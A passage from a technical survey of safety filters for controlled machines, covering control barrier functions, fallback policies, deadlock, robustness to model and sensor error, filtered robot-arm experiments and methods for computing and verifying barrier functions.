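Suppose the fallback policy could keep the system safe from the starting state, and the monitor accepts a proposed input only if the fallback could also keep it safe from the next state onwards. After an accepted input, the fallback can still keep the system safe, because the monitor checked this. After a rejected input, the filter applies the fallback, and the next state lies on a path that the fallback can continue safely. By induction, the fallback can keep the system safe after every step.

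The argument does not depend on how the proposals are generated, so it covers a network trained on the wrong reward, a network that an attacker has manipulated, and a replacement installed next year. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves a similar result for any task controller when the requirements are written in temporal logic, a formal language that can express the order in which events must happen. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes that even the fallback policy can be arbitrary, provided that the monitor correctly predicts whether it will succeed. A poor fallback policy only makes the safe set smaller, as gentle braking did for the car.

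The argument relies on several assumptions about the system downstream of the controller, including that every input passes through the filter. If the network can also release the handbrake or change the value of α, the calculation no longer describes what the car will do.

The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the state. Wabersich and colleagues assume direct and continuous measurements. If a range sensor reads 2 m too long, the switching filter brakes 2 m too late and the car hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) observes that existing filters rely on a backup that never uses the outputs of learned components, and considers this far too conservative for robots that need learned perception to do their task. Such a robot can use a learned detector in its filter, but the guarantee then holds only while the detector is right.

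As with a barrier certificate, the safe set must be valid for the real system and exclude every failure that matters. The filter's computation must also finish in time, since a system moving at 20 m/s travels 2 m during a delay of a tenth of a second. A predictive filter that runs late can apply the next input from its last plan, but only if that plan is stored where the delay does not affect it.

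The handover also needs checking. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that the logic for passing control between redundant systems has its own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms usually neglects.

### Deadlock

A safety filter keeps a system safe but can prevent it from reaching its goal. For example, suppose a vehicle at position (x, y), in metres, takes its velocity as input. Its controller commands ẋ = x + 4y and ẏ = −x − 3y, which brings the vehicle to the origin from anywhere, although not in a straight line. If there is a wall along y = −1 and we add the CBF filter with h = y + 1, then at the wall the filter removes any velocity towards it and leaves the velocity along it unchanged.

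At (4, −1) the controller proposes the velocity (0, −1), straight into the wall. The filter outputs (0, 0), and the vehicle stops there permanently. From (3.5, −1) the vehicle slides back along the wall to x = 3, then leaves the wall and reaches the origin. At (5, −1) the controller proposes (1, −2), and the filter outputs (1, 0). The vehicle never crosses the wall, but it slides away from the origin and never reaches it. Its distance from the deadlock point (4, −1) grows as e^t, so after 3 seconds it is at about x = 24.

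Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that such a filter can create unwanted resting points only on the boundary of the safe set. At a resting point h does not change, so ḣ = 0. If the filter is intervening there, the condition holds with equality, ḣ = −α(h), so h = 0 and the point is on the boundary. If it is not intervening, the original controller would also have stopped there. For a given safe set, the resting points don't depend on α or on which CBF describes the set, so tuning α cannot remove them.

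Whether a system gets stuck depends on whether nearby trajectories approach the resting point. In the wall example they move away, so a vehicle stops there only if it starts on exactly the right path. For systems with two state variables and a bounded failure set, such as a pillar in a room, Mestres and colleagues show that the number of unwanted resting points is odd, so there is always at least one. They also give an example of a nonconvex failure set for which every stabilising controller produces a resting point that attracts nearby trajectories. Similarly, a robot can get stuck in a dead-end corridor that lies on the direct line to its goal.

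Some of these problems have remedies. Mestres and colleagues show how to choose the filter's parameters so that trajectories stay bounded, under mild assumptions, and systems with two variables do not circle forever. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) derives conditions under which a filtered linear system still reaches its target from every starting state. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a learning method that adjusts α online to shorten predicted deadlocks. By the result above, when there is a single constraint, this adjustment can change which trajectories end at a resting point but not whether the point exists. Where these remedies fail, a planner above the filter has to choose another route.

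### Training with the filter in place

A filter lets a learning program try random inputs on a real machine without crashing it, but it can also hide the consequences of those inputs. At 60 m from the wall and 20 m/s, with α = 0.5, the CBF filter turns every proposal from −2.5 to +5 m/s² into braking at 2.5 m/s². The car moves identically in each case, so a reward based on its motion is the same whether the learner proposes braking or accelerating. Without the filter, the trained controller may accelerate towards the wall. The trainer can subtract a penalty whenever the filter intervenes, but this changes the objective that the learner optimises.

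*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that research has focused mostly on monitors and fallback policies, with little attention to how filters intervene. Most filters either pass a proposal or override it, and the paper counts the quadratic program among these because it leaves some proposals unchanged and projects the rest. The paper instead proposes smoothly combining the learned and fallback policies.

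### Tests on real machines

Aviation engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A well-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, which monitors the aircraft while a human flies it. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a training flight, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

Wabersich and colleagues describe several hardware demonstrations of safety filters. Using only onboard sensors and computing, a backup filter kept a racing drone inside a fixed region while a pilot flew it at 100 km/h. A CBF filter with a margin for unmodelled brake behaviour kept a semi-trailer truck safe under a controller that balanced speed tracking against passenger comfort. On a four-legged robot, a slower predictive filter and a fast low-level one used the same CBF constraint so that the feet landed only on suitable footholds. Another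 filter adjusted the movements of a robot arm in an industrial kitchen that it shared with staff. These cases show that filters can run fast enough on real machines, but the article does not report how many runs or failures there were, so they do not establish a failure rate.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) adds a fallback to TaxiNet, a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A detector flags images on which the network is likely to fail. One version of the fallback then takes the aircraft's position from GPS, and another slows the aircraft down. In two examples the network alone steers off the runway, and slowing down prevents it. The detector and fallback reduce the system's rate from 33 to 25 cycles per second.

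### Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction such as "close the drawer" into robot movements. They learn from human demonstrations, and nobody has proved that they avoid obstacles. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a CBF filter on two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, using a real Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. The researchers ran each combination of task, model and method 20 times.

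The arm hit the obstacle in all 80 runs without the filter and in none with it. However, the arm completed the task less often with the filter in three of the four cases. The table gives the fraction of runs in which the arm completed the task, whether or not it collided.

| Task and model | No filter | Filter | Filter, varied paths | Filter, avoidance paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
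| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to the filter pushing the arm into positions that the demonstrations do not cover, where the model proposes useless movements. The last two columns show models trained on the same number of demonstrations but with more variety. In one set, people completed the task along curved or offset paths with no obstacle, and in the other they steered around an obstacle in several ways. Both sets restored most of the lost performance, and usually raised it above the unfiltered level. The filter was still necessary. Without it, the retrained π0.5 models avoided collisions on the sponge task in only 80% and 65% of runs, and in 50% and 35% with unfamiliar obstacles.

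Including runs with the retrained models, the arm had no collisions in 240 filtered runs with familiar obstacles. If the runs are comparable, this is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.2%. A learned detector locates the obstacle, and an obstacle it misses does not appear in h. The guarantee covers only the gripper end of the arm, which the filter represents as an ellipsoid, so the condition does not constrain the elbow. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026) extend filtering to more of the robot's body.

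Another experiment shows that a "least restrictive" filter can be very restrictive in practice. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot arm lifted a bag, which spilled in every run without a filter. A switching filter, which overrides the proposed action entirely when it intervenes, prevented most of the motion. A CBF filter with the same value function allowed more of it. The paper also tests filtering on a learned manipulation policy from three starting positions, with 20 trials each. From one position, the CBF filter sometimes pushed the policy into unfamiliar states and lowered its success rate, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

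Filters can also enforce rules that depend on what objects are. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) distinguishes geometric filters, which keep a robot arm clear of obstacles, from semantic filters, which might stop it from carrying a full cup over a keyboard. A semantic filter needs a program to decide which objects the rule covers, and that program's mistakes make the safe set wrong.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model sets goals every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller runs the machine and a filter checks the outputs. Du and Chan treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance that is unlikely to exceed a given size, and they name the lack of formal stability proofs as the main open problem. In some of these systems the language model also sets the constraints. The argument that the filter works for any upstream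 controller then does not cover the language model, because the model helps define the safe set.

*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a simulated lane-keeping task on slippery roads. A language model turns the driver's instructions into a safe set, and a certificate constrains the steering and speed so that the expected probability of staying in the set stays above a chosen level. If the model misreads the instruction, the certificate holds for the wrong set. After each run, a second language model reviews the driving record and the driver's latest instruction, and can correct the set for the next run.

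## When the model of the dynamics is wrong

Every proof so far assumes that the model of the dynamics is exact, so even a correct proof does not guarantee safety when the model is wrong. Suppose the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the modelled 5, and the car is on the edge of its certified set, 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The filter brakes fully, as the proof requires, but the car needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the wall at √(400 − 2·4·40), about 9 m/s.

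A filter that brakes earlier reduces the damage but does not prevent it. If the brakes deliver four-fifths of every command, a coasting car under the CBF filter with α = 0.5 still hits the wall at about 3 m/s, because the filter always depends on harder braking later.

An engineer who allows for such errors needs a longer gap. The table gives the gap required at 20 m/s as the allowances accumulate.

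| What the design allows for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Brakes deliver 5 m/s² at once | 40 m |
| Brakes deliver only 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| Brakes also respond half a second late | 60 m |
| Sensors also misread the gap by up to 2 m and the speed by up to 0.5 m/s | 65 m |

Each row replaces an exact value with a bound on the error, and the guarantee holds only if the actual error stays within that bound.

### Worst-case bounds

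Let the real dynamics be ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + e, where e is everything the model omits. A robust CBF requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst e within a stated limit:

∇h·(f + gu) + min over e of ∇h·e ≥ −αh.

Suppose a current of up to 0.2 m/s acts on the boat, and consider only the right bank, with h = 9 − x. With α = 0.5, the condition is u ≤ 0.5h − 0.2. This preserves the original guarantee that the boat never touches the bank, provided the current never exceeds 0.2 m/s. In still water, however, the condition needlessly stops a helmsman who steers towards the bank 40 cm short of it.

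The assumed limit must also be small enough for the inputs to counteract. If the engineer assumes currents of up to 1.2 m/s, the 1 m/s thruster cannot hold the boat against the strongest of them, and no safe set remains, even if the true current is only 0.2 m/s.

A set that is invariant under a large range of errors is also invariant under any smaller range inside it. Wabersich and colleagues use this fact to start with a large error limit and reduce it as evidence accumulates. But if the limit is too small, the system can leave the set.

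Predictive filters allow for errors by planning further inside the constraints. If the current can displace the boat by 20 cm each second, the boat could be 2 m from its planned position after ten seconds. A ten-second plan must therefore end at least 2 m from the bank or include corrections along the way. If an unexpected push leaves the system with no acceptable plan, the filter has no control input to apply. Engineers often let plans violate the constraints but penalize violations heavily. This ensures that a plan exists, but the violation may not shrink to zero afterwards.

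### Input-to-state safety

Now suppose the boat's filter ignores the current and requires only u ≤ 0.5h. With a current of 0.2 m/s towards the bank,

ḣ ≥ −0.5h − 0.2.

The right-hand side is zero at h = −0.4, so the boat never goes more than 40 cm past the line. In general, if the model error changes ḣ by at most e, the larger set h ≥ −e/α is forward invariant. Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety.

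The guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows. If the current is twice as strong as expected, the boat overshoots the line by 80 cm. An engineer who knows the limit on the error can recover the original guarantee by drawing the line 40 cm inside the real bank. A larger α also reduces the overshoot, to 10 cm for α = 2, but lets the boat approach the bank faster.

Input-to-state safety requires inputs that can bring the system back from outside the set. The boat's thruster can do this by pushing inwards at 1 m/s. The car on the edge of its kernel has no such input, so slightly weak brakes cause a crash instead of a small, stable overshoot.

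The effect of the error on ḣ must also be limited, because even a small disturbance can have a large effect. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give the example ẋ = −x + x²u, where x must not exceed 2. With u = 0 the state decays towards zero, so the set is safe. If a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input, its effect on ḣ grows with x². At the edge of the set, ẋ = −2 + 4 = 2, so the state leaves the set and grows to infinity within 0.7 seconds.

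Their remedy is to add the term ∇h·g to the input, which here is −x². The input then pushes back hardest where disturbances have the most effect. With the new term,

ḣ = x + x⁴ − x²d ≥ x − d²/4,

because x⁴ − x²d + d²/4 is a square. The set x ≤ 2 + d²/4 is therefore forward invariant, and a disturbance of 1 cannot take the state beyond 2.25. Kolathaya and Ames also put an adjustable weight ε on the added term. For a constant α, the overshoot in h is then at most d²/(4εα). With ε = 0.1, this halves the boat's overshoot to 20 cm, but also keeps the boat 20 cm from the bank in still water.

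Not every error enlarges the set. Xu and colleagues show that if the error vanishes at the boundary and grows slowly enough outside the set, the original set stays invariant and still attracts nearby states. Their result does not cover a constant current, which does not vanish at the boundary.

### Adapting to unknown parameters

Some models have the right form but contain constants that nobody knows exactly, such as friction coefficients. The method in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor and Ames, 2019) updates estimates of these constants while the system runs.

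For the boat, let w be a constant unknown current and ŵ the controller's estimate of it, so that ẋ = u + w. Define

H = h − (w − ŵ)²/(2γ),

where γ sets how fast the estimate changes. Writing h′ for the slope of h,

Ḣ = h′·(u + ŵ) + (w − ŵ)·(h′ + (rate of change of ŵ)/γ).

If the estimate changes at the rate −γh′, the second term is zero and the unknown current drops out. The filter then only has to choose an input with h′·(u + ŵ) ≥ 0, a condition it can check. H then never falls, and since h is never smaller than H, the boat stays in the set if H starts at or above zero.

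With h = 81 − x², the estimate changes at the rate 2γx, so the estimated rightward current rises whenever the boat is right of centre, however the boat is actually moving. The estimate acts as a growing bias that pushes the boat away from the nearer bank, and it need not approach the true current.

The theorem guarantees that the system stays in the original set, without enlarging it. It assumes that the model's form is right, the constants do not change, and a limit c on the initial error of the estimate is known. The update must also be fast enough, with γ at least c²/(2h) at the starting state. For a boat 3 m from the centre line, with an estimate that is wrong by at most 0.5 m/s, γ must be at least 0.0017.

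The condition h′·(u + ŵ) ≥ 0 brings back the strict rule that h may not fall, according to the estimate. Taylor and Ames give a counterexample to relaxing this rule so that h may fall at the usual rate α(h). In their example, the state must stay between −1 and 1 and moves at the rate θ + u, with θ unknown. A controller that meets the relaxed condition drives the state into a cycle that repeatedly leaves the interval, for every smooth α and every γ. The permitted rate would have to depend on H, which the controller cannot compute without knowing θ. Taylor and Ames instead keep the strict rule but choose an h that is constant well inside the set, so the rule restricts the system only near the edge.

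They tested this in a cruise control simulation where a car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. The initial estimates of three friction coefficients were ten times the true values, so the model greatly overestimated how much friction would slow the car. With the adaptive filter, a simple speed controller still kept the required distance.

### Learning the error from data

When the form of the error is also unknown, engineers can fit a correction to recorded motion. The real dynamics are then the physical model plus the correction plus a remaining error, which the filter has to account for.

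Data never remove the remaining model error completely. Sensors usually record states, but the correction must predict rates of change. If a position sensor takes 100 readings a second with errors of up to 1 mm, subtracting successive readings can give a speed that is off by 0.2 m/s. In Segway data that Wabersich and colleagues analyse, rates computed this way accumulated nearly twice the error of rates from a smoothed curve. But smoothing also removes real motion that is too quick for the curve to follow.

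Some engineers tune a safety margin by hand instead of calculating a bound on the remainder. Wabersich and colleagues report several hardware tests of this kind. A CBF filter using only a physical model let a Segway slightly exceed its limits on tilt and tilt rate. With a learned correction added, the Segway stayed within them. A predictive filter kept a miniature race car on its track while the driver deliberately tried to steer off it. These tests show that the methods can work, but they give no guarantee for untested conditions.

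A hard limit needs an assumption about how quickly the error can vary. Suppose a crew measures a current of 0.1 m/s at 5 m from the centre line, and the current changes by at most 0.05 m/s per metre. Then the current at the bank, 4 m farther out, is at most 0.3 m/s. If it can change by 0.3 m/s per metre, it could reach 1.3 m/s there, which is more than the thruster can overcome. No finite number of measurements can establish the maximum rate of change, because the current could always spike between two of them.

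Gaussian process regression makes a statistical version of this assumption. It treats the error as a random function whose values at nearby states are similar, and uses the data to calculate a mean and a standard deviation for the error at every state. Suppose there is one exact measurement and errors are closely related over distances of about 2 m. Half a metre from the measurement, the standard deviation is a quarter of its value without data. Four metres away it is 99% of that value, so the measurement gives almost no information there.

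The filter plans for the worst error within a few standard deviations of the mean. If the interval contains the true error at every state and input with probability 95%, the system stays safe for all time with probability at least 95%. Wabersich and colleagues warn that the usual choice of width ensures 95% only at each point separately. Choosing a width that covers all points together usually requires prior knowledge, such as how fast the error can vary, and the resulting interval can be too wide to be practical.

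The sampling method of Sharma and Sivaranjani draws many independent disturbances and chooses an input that satisfies the barrier condition for all of them, without assuming a particular shape for their distribution. For a system with one input, their formula requires 371 samples to ensure, with 99% confidence, that the chosen input violates the condition for at most 5% of disturbances. The condition must be convex in the input, and future disturbances must come from the same distribution as the samples. The 5% bound applies to each step separately, so over 100 steps with independent disturbances, the probability of at least one violation could exceed 99%.

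Wang and colleagues used online learning for their simulated car on slippery roads. The controller was not given the road's friction coefficient, which sets how much grip the tyres have. It started with a bell-shaped probability distribution over the coefficient and updated that distribution using noisy measurements.

In 30 simulated runs on ice, with a target of 90% for the probability of staying in the lane, the certificate met the target for every planning horizon tested. Two comparison controllers kept the car in its lane with a 20-step horizon but failed with 10 steps. In another test, the user wrongly said that the road was dry. The initial estimates of the friction coefficient averaged between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on which language model interpreted the instructions, while the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Measurements lowered the estimates to about 0.35, and the car was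 safe in 94% to 100% of runs. The simulations support the method for this vehicle model, but they did not test how it handles the mismatch between the model and a real car.

### Sensors, sampling and delay

A filter can also fail when its model of the dynamics is right but its estimate of the current state is wrong. Kolathaya and Ames cite lane-keeping robots that crossed the lines of narrow lanes because of small sensing errors, and quadrotors that collided because of delays in sensing and actuation. The usual remedy was a buffer, but there was no way to calculate its size.

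A measurement-robust CBF uses a known limit on the sensing error and requires the input to satisfy the barrier condition at every state consistent with the measurement. Suppose the car's sensors report 60 m and 20 m/s, with errors of up to 2 m and 0.5 m/s. The most dangerous consistent state is 58 m and 20.5 m/s, where h is 16 m instead of 20 m. With α = 0.5, the filter must then brake at 3.05 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s². The original guarantee holds as long as the sensing errors stay within the limit.

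For the car, braking as hard as possible is the safest input in every consistent state. Other systems can need opposite inputs in different states. If fog leaves the boat's position uncertain by 9 m, a boat that seems to be in mid-channel could be at either bank. Against an unknown current, it would have to thrust left in one case and right in the other, so no input is safe in both.

A filter that checks the car's state only at intervals needs a margin for what can happen between checks. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second, and the driver may accelerate at 5 m/s² until the next check. From 20 m/s, the car can travel about 2 m and reach 20.5 m/s by then, so it needs a gap of about 44 m instead of 40 m. With checks every hundredth of a second, 40.4 m is enough. These margins assume that the car cannot accelerate harder than it does in the model.

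A filter can handle a delay by predicting the state at the moment its command will take effect and applying the barrier condition to that state. At 20 m/s with a half-second delay, a coasting car will be 10 m closer to the wall by then, which explains the extra 10 m in the table. The guarantee requires upper limits on the delay and on any model errors that affect the prediction.

### Where the error bound comes from

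Each of these remedies starts from a bound on some error. Engineers can take the bound from physics, from a manufacturer's tolerances or from data. Data support the bound only for the states and inputs they cover, and a filter may take the system elsewhere.

Suppose an engineer records a car's braking over months of ordinary driving, in which nobody brakes harder than 2 m/s². Deceleration rises in proportion to pedal pressure, and a straight line through the data predicts 5 m/s² at full pedal. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the tyres can provide only about 3 m/s², but recordings made there would look the same because such gentle braking never reaches that limit. At 20 m/s, the car would need about 67 m to stop on the ice instead of the predicted 40 m.

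The filter relies on full braking, so its guarantee depends on the part of the line for which there are no data. More data from ordinary driving would not help. If the filter seldom intervenes, it also generates little data about its interventions. The statistical methods have the same weakness, since errors sampled during gentle driving do not come from the distribution of errors during emergency braking.

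One response is to assume a conservative braking limit. If the engineer assumes that every road provides only 3 m/s², the car must keep 67 m from the wall even on dry roads. Too much caution can also make a machine useless. Wabersich and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that stood still because its filter overestimated the uncertainty. The researchers adjusted the filter's parameters according to a person's preferences about the robot's behaviour, and it then walked safely around obstacles. Such preferences don't measure how wrong the model is, however. A cautious limit can also still be too high, since the car needs about 100 m to stop when the friction coefficient is 0.2.

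Another approach is to stay near the data. The car's filter could use a fallback policy that never brakes harder than the 2 m/s² in the recordings. It would then need a gap of 100 m at 20 m/s, but it would be safe on both the dry road and the ice. A filter that uses a Gaussian process tends to stay near the data automatically, because the model's uncertainty grows away from them. However, the region with data must contain a controlled invariant set. Recordings made only at motorway speed may not cover one, because a car has to pass through lower speeds to stop. Staying near the data also prevents the system from collecting the data that would enlarge its safe set.

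The third response is to update the model online. Wabersich and colleagues describe an experiment in which a quadrotor learned to fly vertically while a reachability filter kept it off the ground. As the model improved, the safe set grew. The researchers then switched on a fan near the ground, creating wind the quadrotor had not encountered before. With the old model, the quadrotor could hit the ground. Another version of the system continually compared the quadrotor's predicted and actual motion, detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor away from the fan until it had a new model.

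This takes time, and the system needs somewhere safe to wait. In a related simulation with a ten-variable quadrotor model, recomputing the safe set took 206.6 seconds on average, and the quadrotor avoided the windy area until the computation finished. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers more than 4 km in that time. Online checks also detect only errors that affect the current motion. The car on ice behaves as predicted until someone brakes hard, and if that first happens 40 m from the wall, the car cannot stop in time. A deliberate hard brake earlier, with plenty of room, would reveal the problem but make the trip slightly slower and less comfortable.

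Online updating also needs a sensible initial belief. With the update rule that Wang and colleagues use, suppose the initial belief about friction is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a measurement with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives 0.35. The estimate falls to 0.365. If the standard deviations are swapped, so that the belief is overconfident and the sensor noisy, it takes 36 such measurements to bring the estimate halfway down, to 0.625. The belief then has a standard deviation of 0.035, so it assigns practically no probability to the true value. The certificate would still calculate its 90% from this belief, which greatly overestimates the road's grip.

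## Finding and checking the function when there are many variables

Even with a perfect model of the dynamics, an engineer has to find a function h that satisfies the CBF condition and prove that it does. The theorems hold for any number of state variables, but the computations quickly become impractical as variables are added. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) lists finding a valid CBF for arbitrary dynamics among the field's major challenges.

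### The cost of a grid

The deletion procedure and the standard solvers for the value function V store a number for every point on a grid. With 100 points per variable and four bytes per number, two variables need 40 kilobytes, four need 400 megabytes and six need 4 terabytes. The pendulum has only two variables, and Wabersich and colleagues computed its value function on a grid of 101 by 201 points.

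A full quadrotor model has at least 12 variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. A grid with 100 points per variable would need 10²⁴ stored values. Ten points per variable would reduce this to 10¹², but neighbouring points would then be 36 degrees apart in heading.

Aubin's practical limit of four or five variables rises slowly as computers improve, since 10,000 times the memory allows only two more variables. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) still describes grid methods as accurate but restricted to systems with relatively few variables. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested learned value functions in *Contract2Reach*. They could compute a reference answer on a grid for a drone that moves only up and down, but had no reference for a quadrotor with 13 variables.

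### Searching for polynomials

Sum-of-squares methods avoid the grid by searching for a polynomial together with a proof that it works. As in Prajna's weakening spring example, the proof uses a sum of squares to show that a derivative is never positive.

The weight on a spring with friction, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂, shows the steps. First, write a barrier certificate with unknown coefficients, B = a·x₁² + b·x₁x₂ + c·x₂² − d. Its rate of change satisfies

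−Ḃ = b·x₁² + (b + 2c − 2a)·x₁x₂ + (2c − b)·x₂².

Next, arrange these coefficients in a symmetric matrix Q, so that −Ḃ = zᵀQz with z = (x₁, x₂):

Q = [ b, (b + 2c − 2a)/2 ; (b + 2c − 2a)/2, 2c − b ].

If Q has no negative eigenvalue, zᵀQz is a sum of squares and −Ḃ is never negative. The entries of Q depend linearly on a, b and c, so suitable values can be found by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem with efficient solvers. One solution is a = 1.5, b = 1 and c = 1, which makes Q the identity matrix and −Ḃ = x₁² + x₂². With d = 1.81, B is at most 0 on the unit disc of starting states and at least 3.19 wherever x₁ ≥ 2. Unlike the energy function used before, this B decreases at every state except the resting point.

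For polynomials of higher degree, z contains products of the variables, and the same polynomial can come from many matrices. With z = (x², xy, y²), for example, x²y² can arise as x² times y² or as xy times itself. Setting the entries of Q directly from x⁴ − x²y² + y⁴ puts −1 on the diagonal, so this Q does not show that the polynomial is nonnegative. Splitting −x²y² into −2x²y² + x²y² instead gives the sum of squares (x² − y²)² + (xy)². The solver finds this split along with the coefficients of B.

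A condition often has to hold only in a region, say where q(x) ≥ 0. The solver then also looks for a sum of squares σ such that −Ḃ − σq is a sum of squares. This guarantees −Ḃ ≥ σq everywhere, and since σq ≥ 0 inside the region, −Ḃ ≥ 0 there.

The vector z contains every product of the variables up to half the polynomial's degree. For n variables and degree 8, z has (n+4)(n+3)(n+2)(n+1)/24 entries, and Q has as many rows.

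| Variables | Rows of Q at degree 8 | Different entries in Q | Grid points at 100 per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 2,485 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 1,001 | 501,501 | 10²⁰ |
| 20 | 10,626 | 56 million | 10⁴⁰ |

At a fixed degree, the computation grows much more slowly with the number of variables than it does for a grid, but 56 million unknowns are still far too many for a general-purpose solver. The degree also rises quickly. For example, a B of degree 6 with cubic dynamics gives a Ḃ of degree 8.

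A failed search for a sum-of-squares proof at one degree does not rule out a proof at a higher degree. The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, yet it is not a sum of squares. Multiplying it by x² + y² + 1 gives a sum of squares, which proves that the original polynomial is never negative, but the search then needs a matrix with 15 rows instead of 10. Clark's *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* relies on a general theorem of this kind, the Positivstellensatz. It guarantees that if a set of polynomial conditions has no solution, some algebraic identity proves this, but it does not specify the degree needed.

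Clark checks a control barrier function by looking for boundary states where no admissible input keeps the system in the set. When the set is given, he can write this check as a sum-of-squares problem. Finding the set is harder, because the unknown coefficients of h multiply other unknown polynomials, so the problem is no longer linear in the unknowns. One of Clark's algorithms alternates between improving h and the other polynomials, and another starts from a linear model around a resting point. He describes both as heuristic, so neither is certain to find a good set even if one exists.

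The dynamics must be polynomial or be rewritten in polynomial form. For the pendulum, sin θ and cos θ can become variables s and c with s² + c² = 1, which adds one variable to the state.

### Training a network on samples

A neural network can represent V or h without a table, and its size need not grow exponentially with the number of variables. Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach, the best-known method for learning V, in 2021. Written with the horizon τ, its value function is

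V(x, τ) = ℓ(x) + τ·N(x, τ),

where N is the network and ℓ the margin. At τ = 0 this equals ℓ, so the starting condition holds whatever the network computes. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes the training. A program draws random states, measures how far V is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It starts with short horizons and gradually lengthens them.

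The error in V can be large even when the error in the equation is small, as with the false solution V = −1000. On the vertical drone, Lee and colleagues found that DeepReach settled on a solution that labelled nearly every state safe. They compared it with three successors. MPC-DeepReach adds examples from a planner, Steer2Reach chooses training states along trajectories, and their own Contract2Reach works backwards through time, fitting one network for each time step.

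For each system, they ran simulations from a million random starting states, using the controller derived from the network. The table gives the share of predicted-safe states from which this controller failed. Each method is shown at its best learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the network.

| Method | Vertical drone | Quadrotor, 13 variables | System with 40 variables |
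|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 81.38% | 3.71% | 6.60% |
| MPC-DeepReach | 1.41% | 0.14% | 0.25% |
| Steer2Reach | 2.58% | 0.20% | 2.53% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.06% | 0.24% | 3.04% |

DeepReach's accuracy depends heavily on the learning rate. On the 40-variable system, the overlap between its predicted safe set and the states that its controller kept safe, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.52 across learning rates with a standard deviation of 0.48, so some runs were nearly right and others almost entirely wrong.

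Random sampling can miss large errors. The 40-variable system has one "publisher" and 39 "subscribers", and its simple structure gives a nearly explicit solution for comparison. Lee and colleagues compared the predicted and true boundaries on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. MPC-DeepReach had the lowest failure rate in the table, but its boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72% of the slices, against 27% for Contract2Reach. MPC-DeepReach produced no boundary on 9% of the slices.

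These slices occupy a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space. A region covering half the range of every variable contains only 2⁻⁴⁰ of the volume, so a million random samples have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. A real system can still spend much of its time in such a region. For example, every parked car has a speed of exactly zero, a value that random samples of speed will almost never include.

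The theorems in these papers concern exact solutions. Lee and colleagues prove that their time-stepping scheme converges to V as its steps shrink, if each step is solved exactly. *ConDR* (2026) shifts the equation by a margin so that its exact solution is conservative, but the trained network only approximates that solution.

Engineers train neural CBFs in a similar way. Training penalises the network if h is not negative at a sampled failure state, if h is negative at a state that should be safe, or if no admissible input satisfies the CBF condition. When training succeeds, the network meets these conditions for most of the training samples. Testing on new samples estimates how often it violates them elsewhere. Neither result proves that h is a CBF, because the definition covers every state.

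### Proving that a trained network works

If the quantity in the CBF condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the condition holds with some margin at a sample, then it also holds at every point within a distance of the margin divided by L. Suppose each variable ranges from 0 to 1, distance is the largest difference in any variable, L is 1, and the margin is 0.05. Samples at the centres of cubes 0.1 wide are then enough. This takes 100 samples for two variables and 10¹² for 12, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does with a grid.

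Verifiers instead compute bounds on the network's output over whole regions. Take a network with two neurons, h(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals 1 − |x|. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, each neuron's output is at most 0.5. Subtracting both maxima gives only h ≥ 0, although the neurons never reach their maxima together. Linear bound propagation uses a line above each neuron instead:

max(0, x) ≤ (x + 0.5)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (0.5 − x)/2.

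In the sum of the two lines x cancels, which leaves h ≥ 0.5, the exact minimum.

For larger networks, these bounds are correct but often too loose. Verifiers then use branch and bound, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. They split the region in two, or split on whether a neuron is on or off, and compute new bounds for each part. They stop when every part passes or they find a counterexample.

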